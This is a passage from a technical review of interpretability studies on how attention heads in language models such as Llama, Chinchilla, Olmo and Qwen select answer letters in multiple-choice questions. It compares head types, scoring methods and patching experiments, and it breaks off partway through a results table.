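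Token-match is very similar to the synthetic matching task on which the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did no better than chance, yet a Llama model less than half that size gets over 90% right. Connecting an option with its letter evidently doesn't require a very large model, so researchers can look for these heads in small open models, which take far less compute to study than a 70B model. The result also agrees with the suggestion by Lieberum and colleagues that the smaller Chinchilla models had seen too few multiple-choice questions in training.

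A drawback of the 90% rule is that it excludes the 70B base model on ARC-Easy, which scored 98.0% with the question first but 85.6% with the options first, about four points below the cut. The 70B instruct model scored 98.6% and 91.8%. The author describes the difference between the formats as "pretty small", but the instruct model's error rate rose nearly sixfold, from 1.4% to 8.2%. Three other combinations of model and domain lost 30 percentage points or more when the options came first, and one gained 33.

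The rule therefore selects the cases in which the order makes the least difference to accuracy. A model that depends on reading the question first would fail the options-first test, so the comparison would exclude its heads. The rule is reasonable for a study of how models find the right answer, since such a study needs models that do find it. But it makes similar head lists more likely, and the results may not extend to models that handle one format much better than the other.

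### Ranking the heads

For each of the three configurations and each format, the author ranked the heads by their average direct effect on the prediction of the correct answer, then kept heads from the top of the ranking until they accounted for at least 80% of the direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues used the same percentage, but the Llama lists exclude MLPs.

The author describes the method as similar to Lieberum and colleagues' but doesn't state whether it subtracts the mean effect on the four letters. This matters a great deal for single-answer and constant heads. The following heads are invented, and each letter is correct equally often.

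| What the head adds | Average direct effect on the correct letter | Average net direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to the correct letter only | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 to B on every prompt | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to all four letters on every prompt | 1 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, all three heads rank equally, although only one helps the model choose. Single-answer and constant heads would then appear on the list even if their output never changed. The subtraction gives such heads a score of zero, as in the Chinchilla calculation.

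So a constant head on a Llama list may not do the same thing as one on the Chinchilla list. It may help select the answer, or it may only make the model more likely to respond with a letter.

### How the token tags separate the types

To find where the listed heads attend, the author gave every token in a prompt one or more tags. Each of the four labels has its own tag. Within an option, there are separate tags for the whole text, the newline, each of the three tokens before the newline, and the rest of the text. A parallel set of tags records whether the option is correct. Each token of the opening sentence and of "Answer: (" also has its own tag, while all the tokens of the question share one.

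The author then averaged each head's value-weighted attention over the tokens with each tag. These averages cover the option texts in more detail than the Chinchilla plots do, so the author could identify correct-newline heads.

The averages below illustrate how the tags distinguish the types, assuming that a head gives the labels a total of 0.8 of its attention, all value vectors have length 1, and each letter is correct equally often.

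| Where the head attends | A | B | C | D | Correct label | Each incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always the correct label | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All four labels evenly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Identifying a constant head requires both sets of tags, because the letter tags alone can't distinguish it from a correct-label head and the correctness tags alone can't distinguish it from a single-answer head.

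Even then, the averages can hide the small variations that might make a single-answer head useful. Suppose a head's attention to B is 0.92 when B is correct and 0.76 when it isn't. Its average attention to B is 0.8. Its average attention to the correct label is 0.23, compared with 0.19 for each incorrect one, a difference that would be easy to dismiss as noise.

These averages include only prompts that the model answered correctly. Because accuracy was above 90%, this leaves out few prompts, but they include some of the most informative ones for single-answer heads. If a head that favours B contributes to the model's mistakes, its effect should appear on questions where the model wrongly answers B.

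### Nearly the same heads in both formats

The head lists for the two formats were nearly identical in each of the three configurations. The heads with the largest effects were the same and in the same order, and very few heads appeared on only one list.

This comparison is between formats within one model. The author's statement that the result "holds across question domains, model sizes, and base/instruct models" means that the two lists were similar in all three configurations. It doesn't mean that the 3B and 70B models share particular heads, which would make little sense because they have different numbers of layers and heads.

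Similar lists also don't show that the heads have the same attention patterns in both formats. A head could rank high on both lists while attending to the correct label in one format and to the final tokens in the other. The author recognises the related possibility that a model uses correct-answer features in the question-first format and another method in the options-first format, but relies on the same heads to produce the letter in both.

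The post defines correct-label heads as those that give "significant" attention to the label of the correct option, and correct-newline heads as those that give it to that option's newline. It describes late heads as attending mainly to the last few tokens, but does not define single-answer or constant heads. It gives no thresholds or counts for any type of head and leaves the detailed findings to a linked repository.

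### Matching the names to the Chinchilla groups

The author compares their findings with those of Lieberum and colleagues, so it is natural to match the names between the two studies, though some matches are more certain than others.

| Type | Name in the Llama 3 post | Name in the Chinchilla paper | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-label | Correct-label | Correct letter | Both define it by attention to the correct label |
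| Late | Late | Amplification | Both describe attention to the last few tokens |
| Single-answer | Single answer | Single letter | Inferred from the similar name and the comparison with Chinchilla |
| Constant | Constant | Uniform | Inferred from the comparison and from the use of "constant" elsewhere |
| Correct-newline | Correct-newline | None | No direct counterpart |

For late heads, only the attention pattern matches. The Llama post neither describes the layers these heads are in nor claims that they amplify anything, so finding them in Llama 3 doesn't confirm the role that the name "amplification" implies.

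"Single answer" almost certainly means that a head attends to one particular option, but the term doesn't specify which part of the option. In Chinchilla, these heads attend to a fixed label. The Llama tags also cover newlines and option texts, so a head that always attends to the newline after option C could also be a single-answer head. The difference matters because the newline comes after the text of option C and can hold information about it, unlike the label, which comes before the text.

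"Constant" is the least certain match. A constant head in Llama might attend evenly to the four labels, as in Chinchilla, but the name would equally suit a head that always attends to the opening sentence, or one that always gives 70% of its attention to A and 10% to each other label. Earlier uses of the word by Zheng and colleagues and in the Chinchilla caption make the match plausible, but they don't show what "constant" means in the Llama post.

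Zheng and colleagues also assign the head types functions that the Chinchilla results don't support. They place constant and single-letter heads in a "knowledge recalling" stage and suggest that the attention patterns capture all potential answers, but the Chinchilla experiments did not show that either type retrieves stored knowledge. They also describe amplification heads as increasing attention to the correct tokens, although in Chinchilla these heads attend mainly to the end of the prompt. Because these descriptions are based on the Chinchilla study, they aren't independent evidence that the types recur.

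The correct-newline heads may be related to Chinchilla's content gatherers, which also attend to the end of the correct option but mainly provide input to other heads. The Llama post contains no analysis of how one head influences another, so the only known similarity is where the heads attend.

### Prompt format

The evidence is strongest for prompt format, the only factor that varied while everything else stayed the same. Each model answered questions from the same domain in both formats, and the most influential heads hardly changed.

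Comparing the two formats could also show whether single-answer and constant heads depend on position in the prompt. In the question-first format, option D comes right before "Answer: (", so a head that attends to tokens about five places back might always attend to option D and look like a single-answer head. In the options-first format, the same head would attend to the question. If a head attends to D in both formats, it responds to something about that option and not just to distance. A head that attends evenly to the labels in both formats can't be relying on fixed places in the prompt, because the labels move when the question does. The author's tags contain the information for this check, but the post doesn't report whether individual heads kept their type.

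Lieberum and colleagues also varied the format of Chinchilla's prompts, on a smaller scale. They replaced the newlines between options with full stops or semicolons, and in another test they removed the opening sentence. Neither change made a significant difference when they transferred the attention of the correct-label heads between prompts. They didn't repeat these tests for the late, single-answer or constant heads. Replacing the newlines in Llama 3 would show whether correct-newline heads need an actual newline or only some token that ends the option.

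Findings about the final heads may not generalise to the whole mechanism. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) examines heads that help a model find the items in a list that meet some condition. These heads have a clear causal effect on the answer when the question comes after the list, but almost none when the question comes first. In that case, the model appears to mark the matching items as it reads them.

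This is compatible with the Llama result, although the two seem to conflict. Ranking heads by direct effect favours those near the end of the process, where the model turns its choice into a letter. Those heads could stay the same even if the model makes the choice differently. The filter-head experiments also concern lists in general, while the Llama study concerns lettered options.

### Size, tuning and domain

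The other three factors change together. The table shows what differs between each pair of configurations.

| Pair | Size | Tuning | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B instruct and 3B instruct | Different | Same | Different |
| 3B instruct and 3B base | Same | Different | Different |
| 70B instruct and 3B base | Different | Different | Different |

The domain differs in every pair. If the 70B model had twice as many late heads as the 3B instruct model, the cause could be its size or that it was answering science questions instead of vocabulary questions. The release also changes with size, since the 70B model is from Llama 3.1 and the 3B models are from Llama 3.2.

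This overlap is a smaller problem for similarities than for differences. If a head type appears in three configurations that have little in common, that is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one exact combination of size, tuning and domain. But we know little about how similar the results were. A type with ten heads in one model and one head in another would still be present in both. With only three configurations, a change in size could also make a type more common while a change in domain made it less common, and the two effects could cancel out.

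The effect of instruction tuning can depend on model size. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares 17 models on the same multiple-choice task, with 200 trials for each model. Tuning improved accuracy in the larger Qwen models and in Llama 3.1 70B, but not in the 3B Qwen model or the 3B and 8B Llama models. These results are accuracies, not counts of head types, but they are a reason not to assume that tuning has the same effect at 3B as at 70B.

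The same study found that Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 91.0% when the prompt included a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. On a version of the task that used symbols, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 80.5%. The prompts in the LessWrong post have no chat template, so they don't represent how people normally use instruct models. This is particularly relevant to late heads because a template can change which tokens come last.

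*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports retrieval-transition heads, a type of head in multilingual models, in both the 32-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen 2.5 and the 7-billion-parameter base version. In the base model, they are mostly dominated by English. A head type can therefore appear in both instruct and base models but behave differently, so reporting only that it is present would leave out this difference.

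*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) also provides some evidence on domains. It reports that "select-and-copy" heads, which clearly select an answer, perform consistently across popular multiple-choice datasets. These heads resemble the correct-label type, so the finding provides little evidence about heads whose attention doesn't follow the answer.

One would expect late and constant heads to recur across domains because the prompts share a layout. Every prompt in the Llama study has four labels and ends with "Answer: (", whether the question is about science, vocabulary or a matching word. A head that responds only to this layout will look the same in each domain, so its recurrence doesn't show that it is useful for answering the questions in each one. Testing that would require intervening on the heads.

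The post's experiments did not include removing heads or swapping their outputs between prompts. The post acknowledges that a list based on direct effects gives an incomplete picture and that only Llama 3 was tested. A study of Chinchilla provides evidence of the attention patterns in a second model family, but the two studies used different prompts and sorted the heads separately, without a shared numerical definition.

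### A design that would separate the factors

The simplest improvement would be to run the 3B base and 3B instruct models on both vocabulary and token-match. With four combinations instead of two, one could compare the models on the same task and the tasks in the same model. Because the two models have the same architecture, one could also compare individual heads before and after instruction tuning, for example to check whether a head that always attends to B in the base model still does so in the instruct model.

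To include size, one could use the base and instruct versions of the 3B, 8B and 70B models. With two domains and two formats, this makes 24 combinations. Twelve pairs would differ only in tuning, twelve only in domain and twelve only in format, and eight groups of three would differ mainly in size. Token-match is a good candidate for one domain because it requires no knowledge that a small model might lack. For the other domain, comparing models on questions they all answer correctly would be better than dropping a model for missing a fixed cut-off.

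*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) follows part of this approach for logic problems. It compares the distribution of three head roles under two prompt orders in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Because every model is given the same two orders, readers can check whether changing the format affects them all similarly.

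Each question should appear four times, with the correct option once at each of A, B, C and D, so that an uneven mix of correct letters can't by itself produce a high net score. In token-match, if all the options are single tokens, the labels stay in the same positions when the options rotate. Any change in a head's attention to the labels then comes from the prompt's content, not its length.

A comparison would need numerical definitions that are set before looking at the results and applied to individual prompts, not only to averages. For instance, a single-answer head might be one that gives more than half of its value-weighted attention to the same label on at least 90% of prompts, whichever letter is correct. A late head might be one that gives more than half to the tokens of "Answer: (". Using the same thresholds in every model, and checking whether the conclusions hold when the thresholds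 are somewhat stricter or looser, matters more than the exact numbers.

The sorting should also cover all the heads in a model, not just those with large direct effects. In Chinchilla, 11 of the 32 shortlisted heads (34%) were late heads. That share would be unusually high if only 5% of all the model's heads attend mainly to the last few tokens, but not if a third do. Neither study reports this comparison, so we can't tell whether the types are characteristic of multiple-choice answering or just common in these models.

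Finally, one would remove all the heads of one type and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers. Alternatively, one could use the method from *Causal Head Gating*, which learns how far to open or close each head and classifies it as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant by its effect on performance. This method has already worked on several Llama 3 models. Applied to the 24 combinations, it could show whether constant heads help in some models and not in others, even when their attention looks the same.

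## Scoring each head as if it answered the question itself

The Chinchilla and Llama 3 studies sorted heads by where their attention falls. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii and colleagues instead worked out which option each head favours on each question and scored the head by how often that option was correct. They were looking for high-scoring heads, but low-scoring heads are more relevant here because some may favour the same option every time.

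### The QK-score

The calculation uses two things that a head computes anyway: its query at the last token of the prompt, and its key at one token for each option. The researchers usually took the line break after the option, which can carry information about the option's text. The QK-score of option $i$ is the dot product

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

where $N$ is the last position and $t_i$ the position of the option's line break. The head "chooses" the option with the highest score.

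This is the score from which the head computes its attention, but without the rotation that encodes position. Llama and many other models rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). The rotation makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens. The researchers left it out because they wanted heads that respond to what an option means, not to its place in the list.

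To see the difference, suppose a head has the query (2, 0) at the final bracket of the planet prompt, and the model rotates vectors by 5° per token. All four keys point in the same direction, so the rotation multiplies each score by the cosine of the angle.

| Option | Key at the line break | QK-score | Distance to the final bracket | Angle | Score with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 18 tokens | 90° | 0.00 |
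| B | (1.5, 0) | 3.0 | 13 tokens | 65° | 1.27 |
| C | (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 8 tokens | 40° | 0.92 |
| D | (1.0, 0) | 2.0 | 3 tokens | 15° | 1.93 |

The head's QK-score is highest for B, the correct answer. With the rotation, the head attends more to D, whose line break is closest. Real models rotate many pairs of dimensions at different speeds, so the effect of distance is less regular, but the paper reports cases where the highest QK-score and the most attention go to different options. A head's accuracy by QK-score therefore measures what its queries and keys can distinguish, which isn't always what the head attends to in a normal run.

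### Heads that beat the model they belong to

The researchers used four benchmarks: MMLU, CosmosQA (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a text) and HaluDialogue (choosing the next reply in a conversation). They took about 10,000 questions from each, used 5% of them to find the most accurate head, and tested that head on the rest. Because the test questions weren't used to pick the head, the results don't simply reflect one head among many getting lucky.

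These are the accuracies for Llama 2 7B without worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Model's own answer | Best head |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.7% | 33.6% |
| CosmosQA | 31.1% | 41.4% |
| HellaSwag | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| HaluDialogue | 21.1% | 37.1% |

Among smaller models, the largest gain is 16 percentage points. The abstract gives gains of up to 10% for larger models, but the paper's results include bigger ones, such as a rise from 39.4% to 58.4% for Llama 2 70B on HaluDialogue. They also include losses, such as on MMLU, where the best head of the 30-billion-parameter Llama scored 45.2% and the whole model scored 50.4%. With five worked examples, the advantage on MMLU disappears for Llama 2 7B as well.

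The gain was greatest on a synthetic task, similar to the matching task in the Chinchilla study, in which the model has to pick, for instance, the option that corresponds to "optimal". The best heads of Llama 2 7B were almost always right on this task, and were nearly 60 points more accurate than the model's own answers. So a model can fail to name the letter of the right option even when some of its heads locate that option. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which failed the matching task, may have had such heads too.

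*Listening to the Wise Few* calls the successful heads select-and-copy heads, because they are supposed to pick an option and copy information from it to the answer. They resemble correct-newline heads more than correct-label heads. In Llama 2 7B, using the labels instead of the line breaks gave poor results without worked examples. With five examples the results were better, but they came from different heads. The paper says the Chinchilla study found the same weakness, but Chinchilla's six correct-label heads attended to labels on prompts without examples.

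### The same heads across datasets and tuning

Two heads of Llama 2 7B, L14 H24 and L14 H20, were among the best 5% on all four benchmarks. They also kept working on the synthetic task when the list grew to 24 options, while the model's own accuracy fell below chance. When the researchers translated the synthetic task into Italian, French and Russian, seven of the ten best heads were the same in all four languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, L17 H24 was in the top 1% on every benchmark.

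The paper compares individual heads before and after instruction tuning, which the Llama 3 post did not do. It reports a "big intersection" between the most reliable heads of Llama 3.1 8B and those of its instruct version, but gives no number. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, heads L18 H3, L20 H4 and L21 H11 performed well on the real benchmarks in the base model and were among the best on the synthetic task in both the base and instruct versions.

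The researchers found select-and-copy heads in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly in the middle layers, though in Qwen 2.5 1.5B they are closer to the end (layers 16 to 22 of 28). Newer Llama models have more of them than Llama 2 7B. These findings are good evidence that heads which find the right option recur across models, but they don't show that heads with a fixed preference do too.

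### Two extra options that are never correct

Every question in these experiments had two additional options, E and F, which read "I don't know" and "None of the above" and were never correct. The researchers added them to absorb the model's uncertainty. An appendix also uses them to compare each head's accuracy on the six-option questions with its accuracy on the same questions with only A to D.

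Good heads scored about the same on both. Many others scored about 25% on the four-option questions. Each letter was correct on exactly a quarter of the questions, so a head can get 25% in different ways, and the appendix lists three. Some heads always choose the same option, usually the last. Some choose more or less at random. Others respond to the question but answer it badly.

Adding options E and F distinguishes heads that weakly favor the right answer from heads that guess or always choose the last option. A head that always chooses the last option switches from D, which is correct a quarter of the time, to F, which is never correct. The accuracy of a head that guesses falls from one in four to one in six. A head that weakly favors the right answer rarely chooses E or F, so its accuracy stays about the same. These differences are large enough to see in a single head, because sampling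 error in this range is only about 2 points with about 500 questions.

| What the head does | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with six options |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the last option | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses | 25% | 16.7% |
| Responds to the question, but badly | 25% | about 25% |
| Always chooses B | 25% | 25% |

The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the same arithmetic and shows a limit on what the test can find. A head that is fixed on B is unaffected by options added at the end of the list, so it looks like a weak answerer. Telling the two apart would require checking which letters the head chooses. The paper reports that heads with a fixed choice drop to nearly 0%, so those heads must have switched to E or F when those options appeared.

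That makes them slightly different from the single-answer heads of the Chinchilla study, which defined them by letter. Every question in that study had four options, so a head fixed on D would have looked identical to one fixed on the end of the list. Alternatively, the heads may be responding to the wording of E and F, which is the same on every question, rather than to their place in the list. Replacing E and F with ordinary wrong answers would show which explanation is right.

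Even so, this is independent evidence for single-answer heads of some kind, because the researchers used other models and another measure, and didn't start from a shortlist of heads that raise the correct letter. Without such a shortlist, though, nothing shows that the heads they found affect the answer. The appendix presents the three groups as an intuition outside the paper's main subject and doesn't count or name the heads in each.

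Two other results suggest that fixed choices are common. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, many heads in the earlier layers score close to zero on the synthetic task. Random guessing would score 16.7%, so these heads must choose a wrong option, such as E or F, almost every time. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, up to 25 of the 28 heads per layer chose F in layers shortly before the middle of the network, whether or not the model answered correctly. The paper interprets this as uncertainty, taking F to be "I don't know". However, its prompt templates give F as "None of the above", so the heads may just favour the last option.

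If most heads in a layer make the same fixed choice, a few single-answer heads on a shortlist are less surprising than they seem.

The same analysis found that all 28 heads in the first layer choose A on every question, which the paper describes as a preference for position. The result probably comes from a tie. Every option ends with the same token, and a first-layer key depends only on its token until the model applies the rotation, so all six scores would be equal. Software that looks for the highest value normally returns the first one when values are tied.

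### Good heads with favourite letters

Heads with a fixed choice overlap somewhat with heads that find the right option. The table below shows each head's accuracy by the letter of the correct option, for Llama 2 7B on MMLU. A head with no preference would have similar numbers across its row, and a perfect single-answer head would have 100% in one column and 0% in the others.

| Head | Worked examples in the prompt | A | B | C | D |
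|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L14 H20 | 0 | 43.9% | 9.0% | 10.8% | 60.2% |
| L14 H20 | 5 | 78.2% | 40.5% | 25.2% | 12.4% |
| L14 H24 | 0 | 30.7% | 58.5% | 33.2% | 14.4% |
| L14 H24 | 5 | 14.3% | 49.7% | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| L15 H23 | 0 | 30.9% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 63.6% |
| L15 H23 | 5 | 71.2% | 36.3% | 14.7% | 27.0% |

L14 H20 and L14 H24 are the two most reliable heads in this model, but without examples, one is most accurate when the correct answer is A or D and the other when it is B. The model's own accuracy is even more uneven, at 73.4% when A is correct and 0.6% when C is. Other researchers have traced such biases to particular heads by intervening on them.

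The favourite letter changes with the prompt. L15 H23 and L14 H20 both favour D without examples and A with five. From the prompt without examples alone, one might have classified L15 H23 as a single-answer head for D. It is therefore risky to assume that a head always favours the same letter, and a claim that single-answer heads recur across formats should specify whether each head keeps its letter.

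The scores may also change if the model reasons first. *Think, Align, Select*, by Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, reports that writing out reasoning before the answer strengthens the match between queries and keys and makes it easier to select the right answer from them.

### Copy heads in a model that reads images

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found that when models answer multiple-choice questions about images, their accuracy depends on details of the prompt format, such as whether the options have letters or numbers. They looked for heads that might explain why in one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL.

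For every head, the researchers measured the attention from the answer position to each option's symbol and subtracted the second-highest value from the highest. A head that gives 0.5 to one symbol, 0.2 to another and less to the rest has a margin of 0.3. They averaged these margins over the questions in V*Bench, a benchmark of high-resolution images, and listed the ten heads with the largest average margins for each of four sets of symbols: capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals. Four heads, which they call copy heads, appeared on all four lists: L14 H6, L17 H8, L20 H8 and L24 H21.

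They then compared the combined margin of these four heads with the model's accuracy. A-OKVQA, the second benchmark, asks general-knowledge questions about images.

| Symbols | Margin, V*Bench | Accuracy, V*Bench | Margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters | 0.651 | 80.10% | 0.609 | 87.51% |
| Capital letters | 0.648 | 79.58% | 0.596 | 87.64% |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.69% | – | – |
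| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.45% | 0.526 | 85.73% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.34% | 0.509 | 86.19% |

The correlation is 0.934 on V*Bench and 0.930 on A-OKVQA, but each value comes from very few points. With four points, the usual 95% interval around 0.93 runs from about −0.3 to almost 1, and with five it starts at about 0.3. The A-OKVQA column also seems to contain an error, since the paper's full results give 86.19% for numbers, not Roman numerals. Swapping the two figures would raise that correlation to about 0.98. Either way, the choice of symbols could affect both attention and accuracy without one causing the other.

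The main problem with using the margin to classify heads is that it ignores which option is correct. A single-answer head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the second option and nothing to the others has a margin of 0.8 on every question, as high as that of a perfect copy head. So the four heads could include single-answer heads. Rosenthal and colleagues could check this by subtracting the highest attention to a wrong option from the attention to the correct one. A single-answer head would then have a positive margin only when the option it always attends to was correct.

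The study does establish that the same heads can attend sharply to one option whatever symbols are used. They therefore can't depend on the letter B itself, whether they are copy heads or single-answer heads.

### Heads that don't choose

None of these rankings is meaningful for a late head, because it attends to the last few tokens of the prompt and the QK-score compares only the line breaks after the options. The calculation still assigns the head a choice, because one option will score highest even if the head gives almost no attention to any of them. A late head that adds a lot to the correct letter could therefore score 25%, the same as guessing, or appear to always choose the same option.

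Another problem is that a constant head can get a perfect score. The head in the earlier example attends only slightly more to the correct label than to the others, but scoring it by its attention to the labels would count it as right every time, because only the order of the values matters. It would have the accuracy of a perfect select-and-copy head, even though it looks constant on an attention plot. Conversely, a single-answer head that always prefers B, but prefers it more strongly when B is correct, gets only 25%, although this variation in its attention may help the model.

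*Listening to the Wise Few* also proposes a score that accounts for the strength of attention and doesn't require the correct answers. It multiplies the head's average total attention to the options by the share of questions on which the head's choice differs from its most frequent one. In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the head with the highest score was also consistently accurate.

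| Head | Attention to the options | Share of choices other than its favourite | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select-and-copy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Constant, with tiny random differences | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Single-answer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The product is designed to find select-and-copy heads, so single-answer and late heads both rank at the bottom. Reporting the two factors separately would distinguish them, and accuracy would distinguish the first two rows. Nobody seems to have sorted heads this way, though the researchers already made the necessary measurements.

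None of these scores measures what a head writes after it attends to an option. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead score heads by their contribution to the logits. This is closer to the direct effect used to select late heads for the Chinchilla list.

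## What happens when heads are altered or removed

A head's attention and direct effect don't establish that the model would answer differently without the head. Lieberum and colleagues swapped the outputs of their whole shortlist and of single components, but didn't test the late, single-answer or constant heads as groups. Other researchers have since intervened in open models.

### The layer that settles the answer

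In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They tested the models on questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and a copying task that needs no knowledge. One copying prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors. Each question appears in four versions, with the correct option in a different position each time, so a model that always answers A scores 25%.

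The researchers used activation patching between two versions of the same question, replacing the whole residual stream at the final token, one layer at a time. On the copying task, patching before layer 24 did not change Olmo's answer, but patching from layer 24 on made Olmo give the answer that was correct in the other version. When they patched the parts of the layer separately, the effect came from a single attention head, not the MLP.

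Copying the whole residual stream only at the final token already changes the answer at layer 24 of 32. Heads in the remaining layers can still attend to the options and to the words "The correct answer is", where the states come from the original run, but they don't restore the original answer. These results are more informative than the swap's success alone, because the final state determines the prediction and so the swap must work at some layer.

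This matters for late heads, which may either strengthen information at the final token or collect it from the tokens just before. In Olmo, any head that collected the original answer from those earlier tokens after layer 24 was too weak to restore it. Whatever raises the new letter must therefore depend mainly on information at the final token. Late heads could do this, but so could correct-label heads, since they compute their queries at the final token, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

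### The few heads that raise the letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* also tracks the letter's score across layers using vocabulary projection, which multiplies an intermediate state by the unembedding matrix as if the model ended there. This measures the model without altering it. In Olmo, the score rises most at layers 26 and 29, a few layers after the answer is settled. An early layer with a low score may still hold the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix can't convert into a letter.

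The projection of single heads shows that only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer add a noticeable amount to any answer symbol. Most of these heads also add more to one symbol than to the others, so heads that raise all four letters equally seem to be uncommon in Olmo. Instead, Olmo's MLPs raise all the letters and add almost nothing to the gap between them, whereas most of the MLPs on the Chinchilla shortlist act mainly on one or two letters.

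An earlier version of *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, which uses an older Olmo model and two-option HellaSwag questions, describes the heads in more detail. It identifies 13 components, mostly attention heads, that clearly favor A or B.

| Components | When the model answers A | When the model answers B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Favor A | Favor A, but less strongly |
| 4 | Favor B, but less strongly | Favor B |
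| 3 | Favor A | Favor B |
| 3 | Add little | Favor B weakly |

Seven of the 13 heads each favor one fixed letter, but they support it more strongly when it is the answer. These measurements from an actual model show the kind of variation that a single-answer head needs to have a high net direct effect. The plots include only questions that the model answered correctly, so the predicted letter is always correct.

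However, the table sorts components by what they write, not by where they attend. A head that always favors A might attend to label A or, like a late head, to the end of the prompt. The researchers didn't remove the seven components to see whether the answers changed. The later version of the paper, which uses four options and newer models, gives no such counts and reports only that some heads play letter-specific roles.

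Researchers could use checkpoints from Olmo's training to test Lieberum's hunch that some letter-specialized heads are undeveloped correct-label heads. After 350 billion tokens of training, one version of Olmo answered B on 99.5% of the two-option copying questions. After a trillion tokens, it was right on about 99%. Researchers could follow individual heads between these checkpoints to see whether those that always favor B at first later favor the correct letter.

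### When the options are Q, Z, R and X

Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated their experiments with the symbols 1 to 4 and with random letters such as Q, Z, R and X. With the random letters, Olmo and Qwen first give some probability to A, B, C and D, which are not in the prompt, and then switch abruptly to the right symbols, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. Swaps between prompts agree with this, since Olmo adopts the new symbol only from layer 29 when the replacement state comes from a prompt with random letters. With the digits, A to D get almost no probability at any layer.

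Another swap may explain the detour. The researchers took a state from a prompt with options labelled A to D and put it into the same question with options labelled 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. Again, the swap had its effect at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option ("the second one"), while layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

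If they are right, a head with a fixed preference could favor either a place in the list or a letter. When the options are labeled A to D in the usual order, we can't tell these preferences apart. When the labels are Q, Z, R and X, a head that favors the second place should raise the score of Z, while a head that favors the letter B should still raise the score of B. The early probability on A to D suggests that some components in Olmo and Qwen write familiar letters without copying them from the prompt.

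*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) distinguishes models' preference for certain option letters from their preference for certain positions. Shuffling the letters, so that B could stand next to any option, hardly changed the models' bias toward some answers, while removing the letters reduced it notably. This suggests that the models prefer letters more than positions, though not in every case. Without letters, the bias of Llama 2 13B and 70B rose slightly on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because a preference for a position had been offsetting one for a letter.

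The evidence that the process recurs therefore depends on what is varied. The same layers matter across domains in the same model, even though its accuracy varies a lot between MMLU, HellaSwag and the copying task. The order of events is similar across model families, but the layers and the size of the scores differ. Both also change with the number of worked examples in the prompt. Even the order of events can change across symbol sets. These findings concern layers and the few heads that write letters, so they are evidence that the process recurs but don't show whether late, single-answer or constant heads do.

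### Heads that respond to the choice of symbols

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) looked for the heads that make a model's accuracy depend on the symbols that label the answer options. Mistral 7B, for example, correctly answered 80.4% of the questions in RACE-Middle, a school reading test, when the options were labelled A to D, but only 54.5% when they were labelled i to iv.

The heads were found using pairs of prompts that differed only in the option symbols. One head at a time was patched from one prompt into the other, and the change in the logit of the correct answer was recorded. In Llama 2 7B, only a few heads had much effect, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25 of 32. The two strongest, L18 H31 and L24 H29, attend from the final token mainly to the four option symbols. L18 H31 attends most to the symbol the model then predicts. Two weaker heads spread their attention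 over the text of the question and the options.

L24 H29 resembles a constant head, and L18 H31 falls somewhere between a constant head and a correct-label head. Neither looks like a single-answer head, because neither plot shows a head that attends to only one symbol. However, the plots cover only a few questions, so they can't rule out that a head attends more to one symbol than to the others across questions.

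The search method also finds heads that are not biased. Suppose a correct-label head copies the label B to the output, and the paired prompt uses ii instead. Patching in the head's output from the paired prompt raises the logit of ii instead of B, so the logit of B falls. The head appears to cause the symbol bias, even if it works equally well with both sets of symbols. The heads that Yang and colleagues found may simply be heads that copy labels.

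Their next experiment is more useful for understanding constant and single-answer heads. They altered the outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the model's heads, in three ways. These are the accuracies on MMLU.

| Change to the 32 heads | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.52% | 25.51% | 37.62% | 39.06% | 13.55 points |
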